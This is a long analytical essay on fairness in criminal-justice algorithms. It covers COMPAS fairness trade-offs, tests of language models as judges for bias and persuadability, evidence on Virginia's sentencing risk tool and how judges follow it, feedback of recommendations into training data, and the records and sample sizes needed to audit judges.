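Developers can make a model satisfy a fairness rule, but critics say that this makes it less accurate, so courts would release more people who go on to commit crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, reply that the critics measure accuracy against rearrest. A model can get worse at predicting arrests without getting worse at predicting crime, because arrests don't always reflect who commits crimes. In one set of figures they cite, Black people make up 29 percent of drug arrests but only an estimated 12.5 percent of illegal drug users.

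They compared a standard model with one that had to satisfy demographic parity, which here means rating the same share of each group as low risk. They then checked both against records of who had reoffended within two years. Their counts give:

| | Black people, standard model | Black people, adjusted model | Others, standard model | Others, adjusted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the test | 621 | 621 | 623 | 623 |
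| Rated high risk | 218 | 14 | 82 | 9 |
| Rated high risk, did not reoffend | 63 | 2 | 27 | 1 |
| Rated low risk, reoffended | 107 | 250 | 124 | 171 |

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai emphasize that the adjusted model wrongly rated almost nobody as high risk, but that is because it rated 98 percent of people as low risk. It treats the groups equally because it barely distinguishes between people, and rating everyone as low risk would work about as well.

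The number of people rated low risk who were then recorded as reoffending rose from 231 to 421. Some of them may have been arrested only because police watched them more closely, but we can't tell how many from the data. The argument is correct that lower accuracy in predicting rearrest doesn't prove harm to public safety, but the experiment doesn't show that the harm is small.

Equalized odds, a different rule that requires equal error rates, gave less extreme results. Accuracy on the recorded outcome fell from 74 to 69 percent for Black people and rose from 80 to 82 percent for everyone else.

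The article also claims that race causes higher COMPAS scores, by 12 to 19 percent depending on the method. One method reweights the data. For example, if Black people in the sample are younger, it counts young Black people less and other young people more until the groups' ages match. Another pairs each Black person with a similar person from the other groups and drops people without a good match. The third, a "causal forest", uses many decision trees to divide people into groups with similar recorded facts, then estimates the racial gap within each group.

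All three assume that, among people with the same recorded facts, no unrecorded difference between races affects the score. That assumption is doubtful here. According to the article, the analysis controls for criminal history, but the variables in the appendix are facts such as age, sex, marital status and custody status, with no count of past arrests or convictions. If Black people in the data had longer records, the estimates will include the effect of those records. That effect might still be unfair, but it is different from giving two people with the same record different scores.

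It also found that models amplify bias. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high-risk score in the data, and 2.66 times as likely in the predictions of a logistic regression trained on it. The regression stands in for COMPAS, whose formula is secret. But the data contains COMPAS's scores, not the cases its maker used to build it, so the regression is closer to a copy of COMPAS than to an independent model. Some of the increase may also come from turning probabilities into yes-or-no predictions, which can exaggerate any existing gap. The finding is a good reason to check a model's output as well as its training data, but it doesn't show how much bias COMPAS itself added.

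### Language models as judges

The argument for using algorithms to detect bias applies only partly to language models. Their developers did not train them to predict one chosen sentencing outcome, and courts usually can't inspect the training data. But a court can change a fact in a case and run the model again, as several researchers have done.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had run on 31 US federal judges. The case was a military officer's appeal against a conviction for aiding war crimes. Spamann and Klöhn varied whether an earlier ruling supported the conviction and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic. The defendant either regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation or mocked the court, and this difference had no bearing on the legal question.

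The human judges were 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction of the unsympathetic defendant, and the earlier ruling had no statistically significant effect on them. Posner and Saran gave the case to OpenAI's GPT-4o 100 times, 25 for each combination of defendant and earlier ruling. It followed the earlier ruling more often than the judges did, and whether the defendant was sympathetic made no significant difference. GPT-4o and the judges differed most when the defendant was sympathetic but the earlier ruling supported conviction. GPT-4o upheld that conviction all 25 times, compared with about 40 percent of the judges.

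The experiment doesn't show that GPT-4o would be a fairer sentencer. Remorse was irrelevant to this appeal, but at sentencing it can be a legitimate reason for a shorter term, so a model would be wrong to ignore it there. The experiment also doesn't isolate ethnicity, because the sympathetic defendant was a Croat and the unsympathetic one a Serb. Running one model 100 times on one case is more like asking one judge 100 times than asking 100 judges.

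The result also depended on the instructions. When Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to assess the ruling as a legal scholar instead of deciding as a judge, its answers did vary with the defendant's sympathy. Its written explanations never mentioned sympathy, and neither did the human judges'. A test for bias therefore has to change the facts and compare the model's answers, because its stated reasons may not show what influenced them.

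GPT-4o was outdated by the time the article appeared, so Posner and Saran repeated the experiment on several newer models at different settings of "temperature", which controls how random the output is. Llama 4 Scout favored the sympathetic defendant at both settings, and GPT-4.1 did so at one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher on the sympathetic defendant at one setting and showed no effect at the other. Gemini 3 Pro showed no effect at either.

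Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may have missed the sympathetic details because it received summaries of the longest documents. This seems unlikely, since those details were in the statement of facts and the briefs, which it received in full. Whatever the explanation, a test result for one model and setting may not hold for another.

In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) tested five models for two biases, using short invented stories and changing one detail at a time. The models were two versions of ChatGPT 5 (Instant and Thinking), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. The "virtuous victim" effect is a tendency to see people as more moral because someone has harmed them. The halo effect is a tendency to let one impressive trait, such as a prestigious job, influence unrelated judgments. Liu aimed for ten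 valid answers from each model to each version of a story and took human benchmarks from earlier studies.

| Change to the story | Range across models | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A classmate breaks the person's iPad | Moral rating 0.5 to 1.9 points higher, on a 9-point scale | 0.5 points higher |
| The company sued for discrimination is prestigious | Damages 1.6 to 3.1 times as high | 3 times as high |
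| The embezzler is a doctor, not a receptionist | Sentence 3 months shorter to 13 months longer | 8 months longer |
| The expert witness is from Ohio State, not Yale | Death sentence 0.1 to 0.6 points likelier, on a 10-point scale | 1.5 points likelier |

Claude Sonnet 4 gave no valid answers to the last two stories. The models mostly showed a weaker halo effect than people did, but an equal or stronger victim effect. Only the embezzlement story involves a prison term, and the difference there is not clearly a bias, because a court might reasonably treat a doctor's theft from patients as a worse breach of trust.

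The differences between runs are more worrying. Given the same story, Gemini 2.5 Flash awarded anywhere from $20 million to $325 million. With that much variation, ten runs can't measure a small bias reliably. In another part of the study, Liu reports that an assault victim's earlier consent to sexual contact lowered people's moral ratings of the victim but not the models' ratings. But both ChatGPT versions gave the maximum rating of 9 with and without the earlier consent, so the scale left little room to detect a difference.

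The newest of these tests, *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026), examines how much a model's decision depends on the skill of the lawyers. It uses 15 appeals on which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 model set-ups, including versions of GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then decided which side should win.

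Because Suttle and Lillis assigned the advocates to sides at random, each advocate would win about half the time if skill made no difference. The stronger advocate won about 58 to 70 percent of the time on average, depending on which model was judging. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won 63 to just over 90 percent of the time, and the range for the large commercial models was 66 to 79 percent.

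These figures don't by themselves show a fault, because a judge should respond to good arguments and human judges are persuadable too. A low figure isn't necessarily good either, because a model whose decisions were random would also seem hard to persuade. Suttle and Lillis found signs that some of the less persuadable models were failing to distinguish strong arguments from weak ones.

The appeals did not concern sentence length or race, but the same sensitivity could create a racial gap in sentences. Suppose a well-written defense memo lowers a model's recommendation by 6 months, and 60 percent of White defendants but only 40 percent of Black defendants have a lawyer who writes one. Black defendants' recommendations will be 1.2 months longer on average, even if changing the defendant's race in a file has no effect. An analyst could check for this sensitivity by varying the quality of the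 memo while keeping the facts of each case the same.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released successors to all of their models in these studies. The numbers may not apply to current systems, but a court can repeat the tests on whichever model it plans to use.

### Repeatable answers can still be biased

A court could fix a model's settings so that repeated runs on the same file nearly always produce the same recommendation, but this would not make the recommendation fair. If a model always recommends 30 months when a file describes the defendant as Black and 24 months when an otherwise identical file describes the defendant as White, its recommendations are repeatable but have a bias of 6 months.

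Fixed settings can also hide how uncertain a model's recommendation is. Suppose a model recommends 20 months on half its runs and 28 on the other half. With the settings fixed, it might recommend 28 every time, and the judge could not tell that a slightly different summary of the same facts could have produced 20. To detect this, an analyst has to reword the file, change the order of the arguments and see whether the recommendation changes.

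A biased model may also be harder to notice in court records than a biased judge. If every judge in a court follows the model, they will all share its bias, and comparing judges won't reveal it.

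## What judges do when they are given recommendations

A biased model can affect sentences only if judges follow it, and judges often don't. They may also accept a lenient recommendation for one defendant and reject one for another defendant with the same score, which would add a disparity that was not in the model. The best evidence on how sentencing judges respond comes from Virginia, where courts have scored drug and property offenders statewide since 2002.

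### Virginia's point scale

Virginia's tool is meant to find people who could safely get a milder punishment. It applies to people convicted of a drug, larceny or fraud felony for whom the state's sentencing guidelines recommend jail or prison. It excludes people with a current or past conviction for a violent felony, people who distributed an ounce or more of cocaine, and people whose crime carries a mandatory term.

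A probation officer or prosecutor fills in a form and adds up the points. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) describes the version that courts used until 2013. Being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more earlier adult incarcerations added only nine. Sex, employment, marital status and other parts of the criminal record also counted. The state's sentencing commission based the points on how well each fact predicted a new felony conviction within three years in a sample of 1,500 past offenders. It set the cutoff to select the lowest-risk quarter of defendants.

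If a defendant scores below the cutoff, the official ticks a box marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the cover sheet. When the guidelines recommend jail, which means up to 12 months, the alternative is probation or another punishment without incarceration. When they recommend prison, a shorter jail term also counts as an alternative.

Judges can refuse the alternative, and the Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* leaves sentencing decisions to them. According to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's 2025 annual report, a judge who refuses but stays within the ordinary range is still following the guidelines. Judges must give written reasons only when they sentence outside the guidelines, so the file usually contains no explanation for a refusal.

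In fiscal 2025, courts submitted forms for 4,225 eligible people, and 49 percent of those people had scores low enough for an alternative sentence. Judges gave an alternative to 49.3 percent of that group. About a third of these alternatives were jail terms in place of prison.

The tool is only a point scale, and *Assessing Risk* notes that Virginia makes it public. Tulane University's press release about a study of the tool, *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024), nevertheless calls it AI software. Machine learning would have added little. In Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023), the tool gave the higher score to the person who reoffended in 57.9 percent of pairs containing one reoffender and one non-reoffender. A model with 1,000 decision trees and more facts about each person did so in 59.1 percent, and guessing would do so in 50 percent. Both figures are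 low partly because everyone in the sample had committed similar, fairly minor crimes.

### The effect on sentences and reoffending

The evidence comes mainly from two designs. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges responded to the tool, but that it brought no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. Comparing people below the cutoff with everyone else would not show the effect of the recommendation, because people with low scores would probably have received lighter sentences anyway.

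A regression discontinuity compares people just above the cutoff with people just below it. One point makes little difference to a person's risk but determines whether the judge sees a ticked box. If average sentences jump at the cutoff, the recommendation is the likely cause. The comparison would fail if officials lowered favored defendants' scores to get them under the cutoff, but the researchers found no jump there in defendants' race, age, sex or criminal record. Sentences just above the cutoff were 1.75 months longer than those just below it, with a margin of error of about 1.6 months. The average sentence was 10.7 months. This estimate applies only to borderline defendants in the tool's first two years.

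A difference-in-differences design measures the effect on everyone eligible for the tool, using ineligible defendants to estimate how sentences would have changed without it:

effect = change among eligible defendants − change among ineligible defendants

Suppose the share sent to jail or prison falls from 80 to 78 percent among eligible defendants and from 75 to 72 percent among the rest. The two-point fall looks like a success for the tool, but the estimated effect is an increase of one point. In Virginia, with 64,675 cases from two years before and two years after the tool's introduction, the estimates were:

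| Outcome | Estimated effect | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison | 1.0 point higher | 0.7 lower to 2.7 higher |
| Sentence length | 4% longer | 0.4% shorter to 9% longer |
| New felony conviction within three years of sentencing | 0.8 points higher | 0.3 lower to 1.9 higher |

All three ranges include zero and rule out a large fall in incarceration. The 2019 draft reported a small but statistically significant rise in new convictions. In the later analysis, the rise is not significant in the main sample, but it is when the sample covers six or eight years of cases, or when the three years start at release instead of sentencing. There is still no sign that the tool reduced crime.

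These results depend on the assumption that, without the tool, sentences for eligible and ineligible defendants would have changed by the same amount. The researchers found no detectable change in the number or mix of eligible cases relative to ineligible ones, which makes the assumption more plausible. They estimated the tool's effect as courts used it. About 30 percent of the people who seemed eligible never got a score, and officials were less likely to fill in the form when a plea agreement had already fixed the sentence.

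The jump at the cutoff and the lack of an overall effect are compatible, because judges also seem to have treated the absence of a recommendation as a reason to be harsher. For example, if the 40 percent of defendants who get the recommendation become 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and the other 60 percent become 4 points more likely, the overall incarceration rate stays the same. Sentences did become more closely tied to risk, however. After the tool arrived, a given difference in predicted risk went with a difference in sentence about a quarter larger than before.

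### Departures by race and age

Incarcerating riskier people instead of safer ones should have reduced crime. One reason it didn't may be that judges made exceptions for the young. Stevenson and Doleac compared the sentences of people with the same risk score, then adjusted for more facts:

| Adjusted for | Black defendants | Defendants under 23 | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score | 27% longer | 25% shorter | 17% shorter |
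| Also the guidelines' recommended sentence | 15% longer | 24% shorter | 11% shorter |
| Also the judge | 12% longer | 23% shorter | 12% shorter |
| Also a second risk estimate that uses race | 13% longer | 23% shorter | 12% shorter |

Each figure also adjusts for employment, marriage and the other traits in the table. The exact percentages depend on the researchers' choice to take logarithms and count a sentence without incarceration as two weeks.

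Judges were probably lenient toward young people because they considered them less to blame, not because they misjudged the risk. Courts have long taken this view, so a judge may accept a 20-year-old's high risk score and still think prison would be unjust. That decision will look like an error if it is compared only with a model's prediction of risk.

The longer sentences for Black defendants have no such obvious justification, but whether the tool made matters worse depends on how the gap changed when it was introduced. Black defendants' sentences grew by 0.6 months relative to those of other eligible defendants, compared with the trend in ineligible cases, a difference that could easily be chance. For people under 23, the relative increase was 0.9 months, and their chance of incarceration rose by 4 to 5 percentage points relative to older defendants. The tool therefore led judges to treat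 young defendants more harshly, though judges didn't follow its recommendations fully.

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations. When the guidelines recommend prison, the alternative could be probation or a shorter jail term, and the result depends on which one counts as following the recommendation.

| Sentence for everyone below the cutoff | Chance of incarceration, all eligible defendants | Black defendants, relative to others | Under 23, relative to older defendants |
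|---|---|---|---|
| No jail or prison | 19 points lower | 3 points higher | 12 points higher |
| No incarceration instead of jail, 12 months in jail instead of prison | 7 points lower | No change | 8 points higher |

Under the first rule, Black defendants' sentences would also have become about 18 percent longer relative to other defendants' sentences, because fewer Black defendants scored below the cutoff. Under the second rule, the estimated increase was 5 percent and not statistically significant. When the simulation also gave everyone above the cutoff the average sentence for their score and guideline recommendation, the estimate for Black defendants became slightly negative. Strict compliance would therefore have reduced incarceration but left young defendants worse off relative to older ones, and its effect on the racial gap is unclear.

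In a 2019 draft, Stevenson and Doleac reported that in the half of courts that seemed to respond most to the tool, Black defendants' sentences became about 17 percent longer relative to White defendants' after its introduction. The abstract of the published article doesn't mention this result. The judges in those courts may differ from their colleagues in other ways, and Stevenson and Doleac warned in the draft against drawing general conclusions from them.

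### A second study of the same tool

The study described in the Tulane release, led by the management scholar Yi-Jen Ho, covered more than 50,000 convictions in Virginia. The recommendations made low-risk defendants 16 percent more likely to avoid incarceration for drug crimes, 11 percent for fraud and 6 percent for larceny. Jail terms were almost a month shorter on average for defendants with a recommendation, and the gap between men and women narrowed. But judges were 6 percent less likely to grant the alternative to incarceration to Black defendants than to similar White defendants, and Black defendants served jail terms averaging a month longer.

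Most of these findings fit with the earlier study. Ho's figures on leniency describe people who received the recommendation, while Stevenson and Doleac's overall estimates also include people who didn't. If judges were more lenient toward the first group and harsher toward the second, Ho's figures would show less incarceration and Stevenson and Doleac's would show no change. The racial gaps are also similar in size, since 12 percent of an average sentence of 10.7 months is a little over a month.

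A racial gap in refusals can also occur when the tool has not changed the overall racial gap in sentencing. Suppose that, before the tool, judges gave alternative sentences to 50 of every 100 low-risk White defendants and 44 of every 100 low-risk Black defendants, and that these numbers rose to 60 and 54 afterwards. Judges now refuse the recommendation 6 percentage points more often for Black defendants, but the gap in alternative sentences was already 6 points before the tool was introduced.

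The studies seem to disagree about where the gap arises. Ho found that judges were about equally harsh to Black and White defendants based on risk scores alone, and that the difference appeared when the tool recommended an alternative. In the 2019 draft, the gap in alternatives was statistically significant only among people who had not received the recommendation. Different years, controls or definitions of an alternative could explain the disagreement, and a nonsignificant result doesn't prove equal treatment. But a later revision of Stevenson and Doleac's study reported that judges followed lenient recommendations more often for White defendants.

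Ho's conclusion that following the recommendations reduces reoffending is harder to accept, because judges chose whom to incarcerate. Among defendants recommended for an alternative, about 14 percent of those who received one reoffended, compared with 25.7 percent of those whom judges incarcerated. Suppose half of these defendants have relatives who will supervise them, and 14 percent of this half reoffend whatever their sentence, compared with 26 percent of the other half. If judges give alternatives to the defendants with such relatives and jail the rest, the same pattern appears even though the sentence has no effect on whether anyone reoffends.

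The discontinuity avoids this problem and gives the opposite result. In the 2019 draft, people just above the cutoff were more likely to be incarcerated and 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years of sentencing. Part of the reason is that people commit fewer crimes in the community while they are incarcerated. The draft found no significant effect on new convictions, so this is not strong evidence for prison, but it doesn't support the claim that alternatives reduced crime either.

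### What a gap in refusals proves

One explanation for the racial gap in refusals is discrimination. A judge may trust a low score less when the defendant is Black, or may see the same criminal record as more threatening. The Virginia figures give this some support because the gap persists among people with the same score and guideline recommendation who came before the same judge. It also persists after adjusting for the second risk estimate, which uses more facts about the criminal record. That adjustment should have reduced the gap if judges were only responding to recorded signs of danger that the point scale ignores.

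The other explanation is that judges were responding to legitimate facts missing from the data. Judges in Virginia have stressed that the tool is useful only when acceptable alternatives are available, according to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Virginia Sentencing Commission References Wilson Center Work, UVA Colleagues in Annual Report*. *Risk and Resources*, a study based on 24 interviews, also found that the availability of local programs influences how judges use the results. Suppose 80 percent of low-risk White defendants and 70 percent of low-risk Black defendants qualify for a treatment program, and a judge sends 60 percent of those who qualify in each group to it. Then 48 percent of the White defendants and 42 percent of the Black defendants will get an alternative, even though the judge ignored race.

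Differences between places probably explain only a small part of the gap. Comparing people who appeared before the same judge reduced it only from 15 to 12 percent, and outside the larger counties, those people mostly come from the same county. But two people from one county can still differ in whether they qualify for a program, for instance because one has no transport or stable address. Such differences might explain some of the remaining gap, but that would not settle whether the gap is fair.

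A refusal may also reflect a plea deal rather than the judge's own view. The risk score is available during plea negotiations, and prosecutors and defense lawyers can agree on a specific sentence. If prosecutors offer alternatives more readily to White defendants and the judge approves every deal, the data will show a racial gap in the judge's refusals.

The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Guidelines Data* already covers much of what a study would need, including each person's eligibility factors, points and recommendation. An analyst would also need to know which programs had a place on the day of sentencing, whether the person qualified, and what the plea agreement said about the sentence to decide between the explanations. A written reason from the judge for each refusal would help, but a judge who is unaware of a bias will give some other reason, so the analyst should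 check the stated reasons against the programs' records.

Gaebler and Goel's combined test could also help. It compares how often each group gets the lenient decision and how often its members then reoffend. If missing facts about danger explain the refusals, there is no reason to expect the Black defendants who get an alternative to reoffend less. A more direct test would be to send many judges the same file with the box ticked and change only the indicated race.

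### Do judges override recommendations for good reasons?

An override, a decision that goes against the recommendation, can improve on the model if the judge knows something useful. Suppose 100 defendants awaiting trial have the same low score, and 20 of them would commit misconduct if released. The model recommends releasing them all, but a judge detains ten. If the judge picked these ten at random, about two of them would have committed misconduct. If five would have, the judge knew something the score left out, and if none would have, the judge did worse than chance.

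Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, made this kind of comparison for bail decisions. They estimated that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm, and seemed to use relevant private information more and overreact less to striking events.

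This result weakens the general claim that judges depart from a score because they know better. It also shows why an average can mislead, since forbidding overrides would have stopped the few judges who were good at them. The result doesn't carry over directly to sentencing, where a judge can have a good reason unrelated to risk for overriding a score.

Recommendations can also influence judges without telling them anything new. A judge who wants to release someone may fear bad publicity if that person commits another crime, and a lenient recommendation gives the judge a way to defend the decision. In a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, Albright found that recommendations change decisions by shifting judges' incentives as well as by providing predictions.

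Several Virginia judges told Stevenson and Doleac much the same, which might explain an odd result in the 2019 draft. Virginia has a separate tool for sex offenders that can only lengthen the recommended range, yet sentences for rape fell by about 24 percent relative to other crimes after it was introduced. The draft suggests that judges felt safer giving a shorter sentence when the file contained a low score. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the number of rape cases was small.

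### When some judges follow the tool and others don't

A recommendation can widen the differences between judges if only some of them adopt it. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) noted in a brief on Kentucky and Virginia that one hope for risk tools was that they would standardize decisions. Suppose two judges each give alternatives to half of their low-risk defendants. If one then follows the tool and gives alternatives to 80 percent, while the other ignores it and stays at 50 percent, the judge effect grows from zero to 30 percentage points.

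*Judging Risk* found that Virginia judges varied widely in how much they used the tool and were divided in their attitudes toward it. One judge dismissed it, telling researchers, "I also don't go to psychics." In a statewide survey that the 2019 draft cites, only half of judges always or almost always considered the results, and 38 percent relied mainly on their own experience.

When some judges follow recommendations more often than others, a racial gap can result even if every judge treats Black and White defendants alike. For example, suppose two counties each have 100 low-risk defendants, all with lenient recommendations. In the first, 80 are White and 20 are Black, and judges follow the recommendations 80 percent of the time. In the second, 20 are White and 80 are Black, and judges follow them 40 percent of the time. Across both counties, 72 percent of White defendants and 48 percent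 of Black defendants get the lenient decision.

Albright found that lenient recommendations in Kentucky's bail system widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and White defendants with identical risk scores. The 2019 Virginia draft attributes the growth in this gap largely to regional differences in how far judges adopted the tool. In a summary, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute puts more weight on judges ignoring lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar White ones. Both explanations can be true, but the remedies differ. Training judges who ignore the tool might help if regional differences are the main cause, but it could make little difference to a judge who follows the tool only for White defendants.

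Some judges barely use the tool they are given. Pennsylvania introduced its Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument in 2020 to help judges identify people for alternative sentences. It estimates the chance of reconviction within three years of release from facts such as age and number of prior convictions. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), an interview study, describes how judges resisted the instrument and largely ignored it. A before-and-after study of Pennsylvania sentences would probably find no effect, but that wouldn't show whether the recommendations were any good, because judges hardly used them.

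Even in Virginia, judges' interest in the tool seemed to fade. By its third year the jump in sentences at the cutoff had shrunk, and the share of low scorers who received an alternative fell from 45–50 percent in the early years to 35–40 percent later, according to the 2019 draft. The share was 49.3 percent in fiscal 2025, which suggests a recovery, but the state changed the tool in between, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

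### Showing the recommendation at random

The cleanest way to measure a recommendation's effect is to show it to the judge in randomly chosen cases and withhold it in the rest. Apart from the recommendation, the two sets of cases will then be alike on average, even in facts that nobody recorded. Researchers ran such a trial with a bail risk assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin.

Random assignment even helps with selective labels, the problem that nobody can observe how detained people would have behaved if released. Suppose each group has 1,000 cases, and the judge either requires cash bail or releases the defendant without it.

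| | Judge sees the assessment | Judge doesn't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail | 720 | 700 |
| Of these, commit misconduct | 90 | 100 |
| Of these, stay out of trouble | 630 | 600 |

Nobody knows how many of the 1,000 would have stayed out of trouble if released without cash bail, but the number should be about the same in both groups. The judge who saw the assessment released 30 more of the people who would have stayed out of trouble, and so required bail unnecessarily in 30 fewer cases. That judge also released 10 fewer people who went on to commit misconduct.

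In Dane County, the recommendations did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate in this sense. Replacing the judge with the risk score, or with a large language model, would have produced worse decisions. Elsewhere, most bail judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. Both findings could be true, because the places, tools and judges were different, and judges whose overrides are poor may still do reasonably well over all their cases. A court can't assume that a result from another place applies to its own judges.

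A trial like this can underestimate the tool's effect, because a judge who sees the assessment in half of the cases may learn from it and decide the other half differently. Assigning whole courthouses to use the tool or not would avoid this, but would require many courthouses. A trial that measures accuracy also doesn't measure disparity. To find out whether a sentencing recommendation reduces bias, researchers would have to measure the racial gap and the differences between judges, both with and without the recommendation.

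### How recommendations get into later training data

Once judges have seen a recommendation, their sentences no longer show what they would have done without it. Suppose one judge would give 36 months for a burglary and another 12, and a usual-sentence model recommends 24. If both move halfway toward the recommendation, they will give 30 and 18. Each sentence is then 6 months from the recommendation instead of 12, so an analyst will underestimate how much the judges would otherwise disagree. The model will also appear twice as accurate, even though it has not changed.

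Developers can prolong an old bias if they retrain a model on sentences that its recommendations influenced. Suppose a court's judges used to give group B 30 months in cases that merit 24, and the judges who replaced them would give everyone 24 if they had no model. The old model recommends 30 for group B. If the new judges move halfway toward it, they will give 27 months. A model retrained on those sentences will recommend 27, and the judges will then give 25.5, which is still more than the 24 they would have given without the model.

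Selective labels cause a related problem for risk scores. If a tool wrongly rates a group as high risk and judges give its members long prison terms, few of them will have a chance to show that the rating was wrong. Even Stevenson and Doleac's benchmark model was trained on data from people sentenced after Virginia introduced its point scale, which had already influenced who went to jail and for how long.

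Courts could limit the damage by recording the recommendation in every case but withholding it from the judge in a random tenth of them. Developers could train the next model on those cases, in which judges sentenced on their own, and researchers could compare them with the rest to measure how the recommendation affected sentences. A court with 2,000 cases a year would produce only 200 such cases, so a model of the usual sentence might take years to update.

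## Records, sample sizes and legal access

Withholding a recommendation in a tenth of cases is useful only if the court records which cases those were. Every other comparison also depends on records that researchers can access.

### The records an audit needs

| Record | What it makes possible | In the US federal courts |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's identity | Comparing judges | Missing from the Sentencing Commission's public files |
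| How the court assigned the case | Attributing differences between judges to the judges | Not in the case data, so analysts test for signs of random assignment |
| Facts known at arrest | Comparing people by what they did instead of by the charge | In separate records |
| First charge | Estimating the prosecutor's share of a gap | In separate records, which may omit drug quantity |
| Plea offers, including rejected ones | Separating the judge's choice from the lawyers' bargain | The Commission receives final agreements, but rejected offers often leave no record |
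| Guideline inputs | Seeing who had offense levels added, and why | Mostly available |
| The recommendation the judge saw | Measuring departures | The guideline range is available, but the probation officer's recommendation is confidential |
| The judge's reasons | Checking whether a departure had a lawful ground | The Commission receives them, but most districts seal the form |
| Later arrests and convictions | Testing risk scores | In separate records |

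The lack of judges' names in court records has delayed research the longest. TRAC's *The Federal Courts and Public Oversight* reports that PACER, the federal courts' online records system, lets users search by party or lawyer but not by judge. TRAC took nearly a decade to add the names of judges and prosecutors to its own database.

Ciocanel, Topaz and colleagues (2020), in *JUSTFAIR*, built a free database that links federal sentences to judges. They began with 1,265,688 Commission records from fiscal years 2002 to 2018 and worked in three steps:

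1. They looked for a court record with the same district, month and year of sentencing, prison term, probation term and fine. They kept a match only if it was unique and both records cited at least one of the same laws. This left 860,220 cases.
2. They used the docket number in the court record to find the case title in PACER, which usually includes the judge's initials. This left 809,405 cases.
3. They matched the initials to judges who had served in that district at the time. This left 595,850 cases, or 47 percent of the original records.

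To check the result, they drew 400 court opinions at random and found 157 of the cases in their database. The database had the right sentencing judge for 154 of them (98 percent). In the other three, it listed a judge who became involved only after sentencing.

The linked cases are accurate, but they are not a random sample, partly because the sentence itself affects which cases can be linked. Suppose a busy district gives 12 people exactly 24 months in the same month, with no fine or probation. None of them has a unique match, so all 12 drop out of the data, while someone who got 37 months and a $2,500 fine stays in. Whole districts are also missing, including those that cover Chicago and Houston, because their case titles don't identify the judge.

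Ciocanel and colleagues urge the government to release the Commission's data with the judges identified, which would make it unnecessary to match the data to court records held by another agency.

Komarla obtained California's prison data through public records requests, but the prison agency refused to release gender, risk scores and records of rehabilitation credits, citing privacy and other laws. A county agency can get more data under a formal data-sharing agreement, but such agreements restrict what it can publish. The prison agency doesn't have charging data, because police departments and prosecutors' offices in each county keep their own.

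Virginia has better records of its recommendations, but *Assessing Risk* reports that researchers found scores for only 88 percent of eligible people there in fiscal 2016.

### How many cases it takes

Suppose an analyst has perfect records and wants to know whether one judge gives Black defendants longer sentences than White defendants. Sentences vary for many reasons other than race, so luck in which cases the judge received will distort the measured gap. The standard error is the typical size of that distortion:

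standard error = standard deviation of sentences × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of defendants in the two groups. With a standard deviation of 40 months and 50 defendants in each group, the standard error is 40 × √(2/50) = 8 months.

Under the usual 5 percent test, a gap is statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here is about 16 months. But if the true gap were exactly that large, the estimate would fall short half the time. To detect a gap 80 percent of the time, which statisticians call 80 percent power, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

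smallest gap reliably found = (1.96 + 0.84) × 8 = 22 months

Halving the standard error takes four times as many cases. Reliably detecting a 4-month gap takes about 1,570 defendants in each group, or 3,140 in total.

No judge hears 3,140 cases in a reasonable time. TRAC's *Seeing Justice Done* compared 767 federal judges who each sentenced defendants in at least 50 cases between 2014 and 2018. They averaged 277 cases each over the five years. At that rate, a judge with equal numbers of Black and White defendants would need 57 years to hear 3,140 cases.

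Adjusting for the facts of each case removes some of the variation in sentence length. If it cuts the standard deviation from 40 months to 25, the smallest gap an analyst can reliably detect with 50 defendants per group falls from 22 months to 14. That is still larger than most average racial gaps that researchers have measured.

With so few cases, a result that isn't significant is weak evidence about whether the judge is biased. Significant results are also misleading. Suppose the true gap is 4 months and the standard error is 8. The result will be significant only about 8 percent of the time, and when it is, the estimated gap will be at least 16 months, roughly four times the true gap. About one in eleven of these significant results will even have the wrong sign, making the judge look biased against White defendants.

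Audits of how judges respond to recommendations have the same problem. In fiscal 2025, Virginia's risk tool recommended an alternative punishment for about 2,070 people. The survey response rate in *Assessing Risk* implies that the state had about 160 circuit judges, so each would average about 13 such recommendations a year. If judges refuse about half of them, reliably detecting a racial gap of 6 percentage points in refusal rates takes about 1,090 recommendations for each group. Even if the groups are equally large, that is slightly more than the whole state produces in a year. With ten years of one judge's cases, an analyst could reliably detect only a gap of about 25 points or more.

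### Testing hundreds of judges

An analyst who tests all 767 judges at the 5 percent level will flag about 38 of them even if none has a racial gap. Suppose 77 of the judges have a true gap of 22 months and the other 690 have none. With 50 defendants per group, the tests will correctly flag about 62 judges and wrongly flag about 35, so more than a third of the flags will be false.

Ranking judges by their measured gap is even riskier, because the largest errors end up at the top of the list. Even if none of the 767 judges had a gap, the top-ranked judge would typically appear to have one of about 25 months.

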